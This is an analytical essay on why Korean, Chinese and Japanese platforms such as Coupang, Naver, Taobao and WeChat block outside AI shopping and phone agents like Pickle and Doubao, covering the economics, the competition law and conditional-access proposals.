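The Korean dispute centres on Pickle, an assistant from a company founded in the United States by a Korean. Once a user gives it access to their shopping accounts, Pickle logs in, compares prices, applies coupons, orders and pays. It has no agreement with the shops. The trial service opened in October 2026. Mobile Index, which tracks app use, counted about 577,000 monthly users in November, up from 34,000 in October.

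Coupang's new terms, which took effect on 4 December, let customers use AI agents, bots or crawlers only with Coupang's written approval or by a method it permits. Customers may not hide their identity or bypass its access controls. The rule covers connecting to the site as well as ordering. Coupang had long restricted outside software, but Nam explains that agents are hard to detect because they work through customers' own accounts and ordinary pages. When Nam asked OpenAI's Dots to buy six bottles of water from Coupang, Dots could not open the site.

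These terms bind the customer, so someone who sends an agent to Coupang breaks their own contract with the shop and could presumably lose their account, even if the agent's operator never agreed to them.

Naver first stopped Pickle from posting blog entries and reviews, then on 2 December stopped it from signing in for users. Other shops chose different limits.

| Shop | What it refuses | What it allows |
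|---|---|---|
| Coupang | Any agent without written approval or a permitted method | Approved agents |
| Naver | Pickle's sign-ins, reviews and blog posts | Purchases through Dots |
| Musinsa | Pickle's sign-ins and reviews; agents' applications for product trials | Recommendations in Dots, with the purchase in Musinsa's own store |
| Gmarket | Agents it has not approved | Search, basket and payment through Dots |
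| SSG.com | Agents that contact customer service | Orders through agents |

Businesses outside retail have done the same. Korail, the national railway, blocks agents from booking tickets, and the three mobile carriers restrict agents that contact customer service on a subscriber's behalf.

### China: the 155 apps that refused Doubao

ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, unlike the Doubao that sells inside Douyin, reads the screen and taps buttons in other companies' apps. The phone maker ZTE builds it into handsets. After a preview version appeared in December 2025, some users soon got login warnings in WeChat and Taobao, or had to prove they were human. ByteDance responded by limiting what the assistant could do in games, financial apps and apps that pay users for activity.

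The consumer version came out in September 2026 with rules that ByteDance calls the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. For 30 days, the assistant would operate another company's app only if the developer had agreed. After that, it would gradually start operating apps whose developers had not refused. Developers can refuse at any time, for a whole app, a single page or a particular purpose.

When the 30 days ended on 14 October, 155 apps had refused to let the Doubao AI assistant operate them, according to *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* (杨, 2026). Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66 of them and Alibaba's group for 23, including Taobao and the payment app Alipay. The marketplace Pinduoduo also refused. People can still use all these apps by hand.

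Which apps block the Doubao phone assistant matters more than how many do. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* reports that most of the 151 apps refusing access are near the top of the download charts and cover messaging, shopping, food delivery and banking. ByteDance's own apps stayed open to the assistant throughout, so a user can ask it to shop on Douyin but not on Taobao.

### Japan: preparations, but no clear position

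Less is clear about Japan. Meta has expanded its agent Muse from the United States to Japan, according to 박 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] “AI 비서인데요”…모두의 AI 출시 전 등장한 에이전트 피클*. The payment company SB Payment Service has built a simulator where merchants can try out an agent's purchase, from product search to payment. The simulator uses UCP, a shared protocol for agent purchases, according to 鳥栖 (2026), in *AIエージェントを想定した商品検索→購入・決済連携の購買フローを体験・検証できる「AIコマースシミュレータ」を開発、SBペイメントサービス*.

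The simulator is for shops that want to receive agents. It is not clear how Rakuten, Yahoo! Shopping and Amazon Japan treat agents that arrive without an agreement. Amazon blocked Muse from its American shopping site in September 2026, but its Japanese business may not follow the same policy. Rakuten and LY already sell through their own AI features, which gives them a reason to be wary of outside agents.

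### Why large shops refuse and small ones agree

Suppose 450 people want a kettle, and 400 normally start at a large mall and 50 at a small one. Each order earns the mall a commission of 2,000 won, and a shopper who browses by hand also brings in 1,000 won of advertising revenue. If everyone sends an agent instead, the agents compare both malls, and each mall has the better offer half the time.

| | Everyone shops by hand | Everyone sends an agent |
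|---|---|---|
| Large mall | 400 orders, 1.2 million won | 225 orders, 450,000 won |
| Small mall | 50 orders, 150,000 won | 225 orders, 450,000 won |

The small mall triples its income by letting agents in. The large mall loses 750,000 won, more than half of its income. Of that loss, 400,000 won is advertising and 350,000 won is commission on lost orders. The large mall earns more by blocking agents if more than 150 of its 400 customers would then come back and shop by hand. Enough customers would probably return to a mall with fast delivery and many paying members, at least while few people depend on agents.

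Outside agents also deprive platforms of information about their customers. Greg Buzek, who heads the American retail research firm IHL Group, thinks Amazon's main worry is that it will gradually stop knowing its customers. If Muse makes the choice, Amazon might still ship the goods without learning the customer's reasons for buying them. Amazon uses that kind of knowledge to sell advertising, which brought in about 68.6 billion dollars in 2025.

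Advertising can't be the only reason platforms block agents. Naver still lets people buy through Dots, even though Dots users skip Naver's advertisements just as Pickle users do. Banks, which don't depend on advertising, are also on the list of apps that refuse Doubao's phone assistant. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, describes concerns that vary by type of app. Messaging apps hold private conversations, banks must be sure who is giving an instruction, and shops worry about payments, refunds and who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

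Security does not explain every block on outside agents. Alibaba keeps Doubao out of Taobao but lets its own assistant, Qwen, buy there. It can test Qwen far more thoroughly than a rival's software, which is a fair reason to trust it more, but it also gains if shoppers can't use other agents. Naver and Kakao have announced their own agents too. 智东西's *Muse豆包遭集体“拉黑”，AI还能替我办事吗？* (2026) cites an unnamed industry insider who said that security is the surface reason and competition for traffic is the real one. That explanation seems right for many shops but not for banks.

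Two other concerns are about fairness to other shoppers. An agent can review a product that nobody has used, and a false review misleads everyone who reads it. Shoppers with agents also have an advantage when goods are scarce. If 1,000 people want 100 train tickets and 50 of them have agents that order within a second of the sale opening, those 50 people could all get a ticket, leaving 50 for the other 950. For this kind of reason, Musinsa has barred agents from applying for product trials.

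### Could the law require a shop to let agents in?

Article 15 of China's 2022 Provisions is the closest the recommendation rules come to a right of access. As translated by Toner and colleagues, it bars services from using algorithms to impose "unreasonable restrictions" on other internet information services or to obstruct services that others lawfully provide.

If Taobao's software detected Doubao's taps and logged the user out, Taobao would be using an algorithm against another service. The refusals on Doubao's list are harder to fit into the article. Alibaba declared its refusal and ByteDance's own software now complies, so Alibaba arguably used no algorithm. ByteDance also weakened any complaint by promising to respect refusals. The login warnings of December 2025 fall somewhere between these cases, because WeChat said its existing security checks might have reacted to the assistant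 without any special action against it.

A shop could also defend a restriction as reasonable, and would have a good case where an agent uses a customer's password and the shop can't tell what the customer authorised. Article 15 could also help the shop. The Provisions usually cover an agent's operator too, and an operator whose software flooded a marketplace with requests might itself be obstructing a lawful service.

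The other laws that punish breaches of Article 15 also help both platforms and outside agents. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, forbids companies from maliciously making their services incompatible with another company's lawful service, and from bypassing technical protections to obtain another company's data. The Anti-Monopoly Law bars a dominant company from refusing to deal without a valid reason. Alibaba could be vulnerable under that law because SAMR found it dominant in online retail in 2021, when it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan for making sellers choose between platforms.

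In September 2021 China's industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services, and WeChat began to allow some links to rival shops. That instruction does not settle whether companies may block agents, because an agent acts inside the other company's service, while a link only sends a person there. State television was neutral on the Doubao refusals. 快科技's *央视评豆包手机遭上百款App拒绝* (2026) quotes its view that such clashes are inevitable and that companies will need common standards and cooperation.

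Korean competition law also forbids unjustified refusals to deal, but the courts have made abuse of dominance hard to prove. In the leading case, from 2007, the Supreme Court of Korea sided with the steelmaker POSCO, which had refused to supply a rival with steel coil. The court required proof that the refusal was meant to restrict competition and was likely to do so. It applied the same test in its 2025 ruling on Naver's rankings. Pickle would struggle to meet that test against Coupang because Pickle's users can still buy from many other shops.

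Naver's different treatment of Pickle and Dots raises a separate issue, since Korean law also restricts unfair discrimination between trading partners. Naver could reply that it has no dealings with Pickle, only with customers who share their passwords. It could also point to differences in how the two agents work. That defence would be much stronger if Naver published its requirements for letting agents in.

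Japan's law on smartphone software, which has applied in full since 18 December 2025, binds Apple and Google as makers of operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It requires them to give other companies' apps access to phone functions on terms equivalent to their own, subject to exceptions such as security and privacy. That could help an agent's maker get the same control over a phone that Apple's or Google's assistant has, but it would not require Rakuten to accept the agent's order.

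The Transparency Act doesn't require platforms to give outside agents access either. Its duties mainly protect the sellers on designated malls, and an agent's operator sells nothing there. The Antimonopoly Act covers unfair refusals to deal by any company, but the JFTC would probably have to show harm to competition as well as to the agent's maker.

### Mediation in Korea and a lawsuit in America

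The Korean government has started with mediation. On 4 December the science ministry brought together agent makers, platforms and mobile carriers, who agreed that cooperation was more important than discussing new regulation while agents are at an early stage. The ministry plans to turn the meeting into a standing council to look at foreign cases and Korean practice. Park Chae-geun, Pickle's chief executive, told reporters that he had heard many complaints from the platforms and would put safety first.

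The agreement is weak evidence that Korea needs no rule. Most of the participating companies benefit from being free to refuse agents or choose their partners, and Pickle depends on the platforms' goodwill. Shoppers had no obvious representative among the participants.

In the United States, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon's site. Amazon argued that anyone who buys for customers must be open about it and respect a platform's decision to refuse. Perplexity replied that its agent was an extension of the user, who is entitled to an assistant. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeal court overturned the order in August 2026, and Amazon has since filed an amended complaint. The case does not bind Asian courts, but the same two arguments would fit Coupang and Pickle well.

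### How duties on marketplaces encourage blocking

The rules on labels, opt-outs and rankings apply mostly to what a marketplace shows on its own screens. A marketplace can therefore comply fully with the rules while a shopper who uses an outside agent sees none of what they require it to show.

The same rules give a marketplace an argument for blocking agents. It can say that it explains its rankings, labels its advertisements and lets shoppers switch off personalised recommendations, and that shoppers lose all of this when they send an agent. The argument has some force but is overstated, because an agent that ignores personalised recommendations may serve the purpose of the opt-out better than a setting four menus deep.

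A marketplace that has to label paid placements honestly would also earn less from each agent's visit, because the agents in the imitation-shop experiments described earlier tended to avoid products marked "sponsored".

There is no direct evidence that labelling or opt-out rules caused any of the blocks. Coupang says it is protecting customers, according to 이데일리's *AI '피클' 대리 쇼핑 막는다…쿠팡, 외부 AI 차단키로* (2026), and the fines for a missing label are too small to explain the decision. Privacy and review rules are more plausible causes. After its record penalty over a data breach, Coupang has good reason to worry about software that logs in with customers' passwords. Korean law now also regulates how shops handle reviews, and Naver blocked Pickle's reviews before it blocked the sign-ins, which is consistent with review rules being a cause.

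Blocking outside agents makes some rules easier to enforce. If only Qwen can shop on Taobao, Alibaba is responsible for both the ranking and the agent that reads it, and regulators know whom to ask. But shoppers are then left with the agent whose owner has the strongest reason to tilt recommendations in its own favour.

Blocking can also remove a check on the marketplace. An outside agent that looks up the price of the same product for many users could reveal personalised pricing, and a consumer group could use similar software to test whether a ranking favours the marketplace's own brands. Coupang's terms would require written approval for both. Asking for approval would warn the marketplace, which could then treat the tester's requests differently. Regulators can get round this by using their legal powers, which consumer groups and academics usually lack.

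### Letting agents in on conditions

A shop can let agents in and still control what they do. The American retailer Walmart announced such a system in October 2026. Approved agents can search, fill a basket, place orders and track deliveries. Customers can see what each agent bought, limit its spending, require their approval for every order and cancel its access. Walmart says agents will not see card details or a customer's full purchase history.

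Gmarket's agreement with OpenAI is similar, and WeChat reportedly lets developers of the small programs in its app choose whether AI may use them. Platforms could address each of the concerns behind the blocks by setting a condition on agents' access.

| Concern | Condition the shop could set | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Misused accounts | The agent identifies itself, and the customer can withdraw its access | A genuine agent can still misread a request |
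| Overspending | A limit for each agent, with approval above it | Many small mistakes below the limit |
| False reviews | Agents may order but not post reviews | People can paste in AI-written reviews themselves |
| Scarce goods | No agents in limited sales, or a draw instead of a race | Agents that pass as people |
| Lost labels | The agent must show the shop's "advertisement" marks with its recommendation | The shop can't easily see what the agent tells the user |
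| Lost advertising income | A fee for each order | Shoppers may pay more, and the shop may favour agents that pay more |

These conditions seem to suit many shoppers. In a survey of American consumers by Gartner, a research firm, only 11% would let AI decide which everyday goods to buy, while 31% would let it narrow the choice. Approving each order adds little work for people who intended to make the final decision anyway.

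The conditions depend on shops being able to recognise agents reliably. Payment companies are developing identity checks at payment, but a shop needs to identify an agent much earlier, when it signs in or starts to search. Meta and the software company Sierra are leading work on a protocol that would give personal agents credentials, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined it by late October 2026. An agreement between companies also doesn't guarantee that the technology works. Some Muse users still had trouble at Walmart's checkout, apparently because anti-fraud software treats any automated visitor as a threat.

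The larger problem is that the shop decides which agents to approve. OpenAI announced partnerships with eight Korean businesses at once, while Pickle, which has more than half a million monthly users, has had to negotiate after the blocks began. The American review site Yelp admits only agents whose operators pay for its data. A large marketplace could approve only a few partners that pay well or never recommend a competitor, and describe every refusal as a security decision.

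Regulators could limit blocking without forcing shops to accept every agent. They could require a large marketplace to publish its conditions for agents, decide on applications within a fixed time, give reasons for any refusal and apply the same security tests to its own agent. Japan's Transparency Act already requires designated online malls to tell sellers on what grounds they may be refused service, and the government could require the malls to tell agent operators the same. In China, if a shop refuses an agent that meets its published conditions, SAMR could treat the refusal as a sign that the restriction is unreasonable under Article 15.

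The duty would need a size threshold so that small shops do not have to run an approval process for agents. Marketplaces would also need to be able to change their security conditions at short notice, because a flaw in one agent could expose thousands of accounts overnight. A marketplace could suspend that agent at once and give its reasons afterwards.
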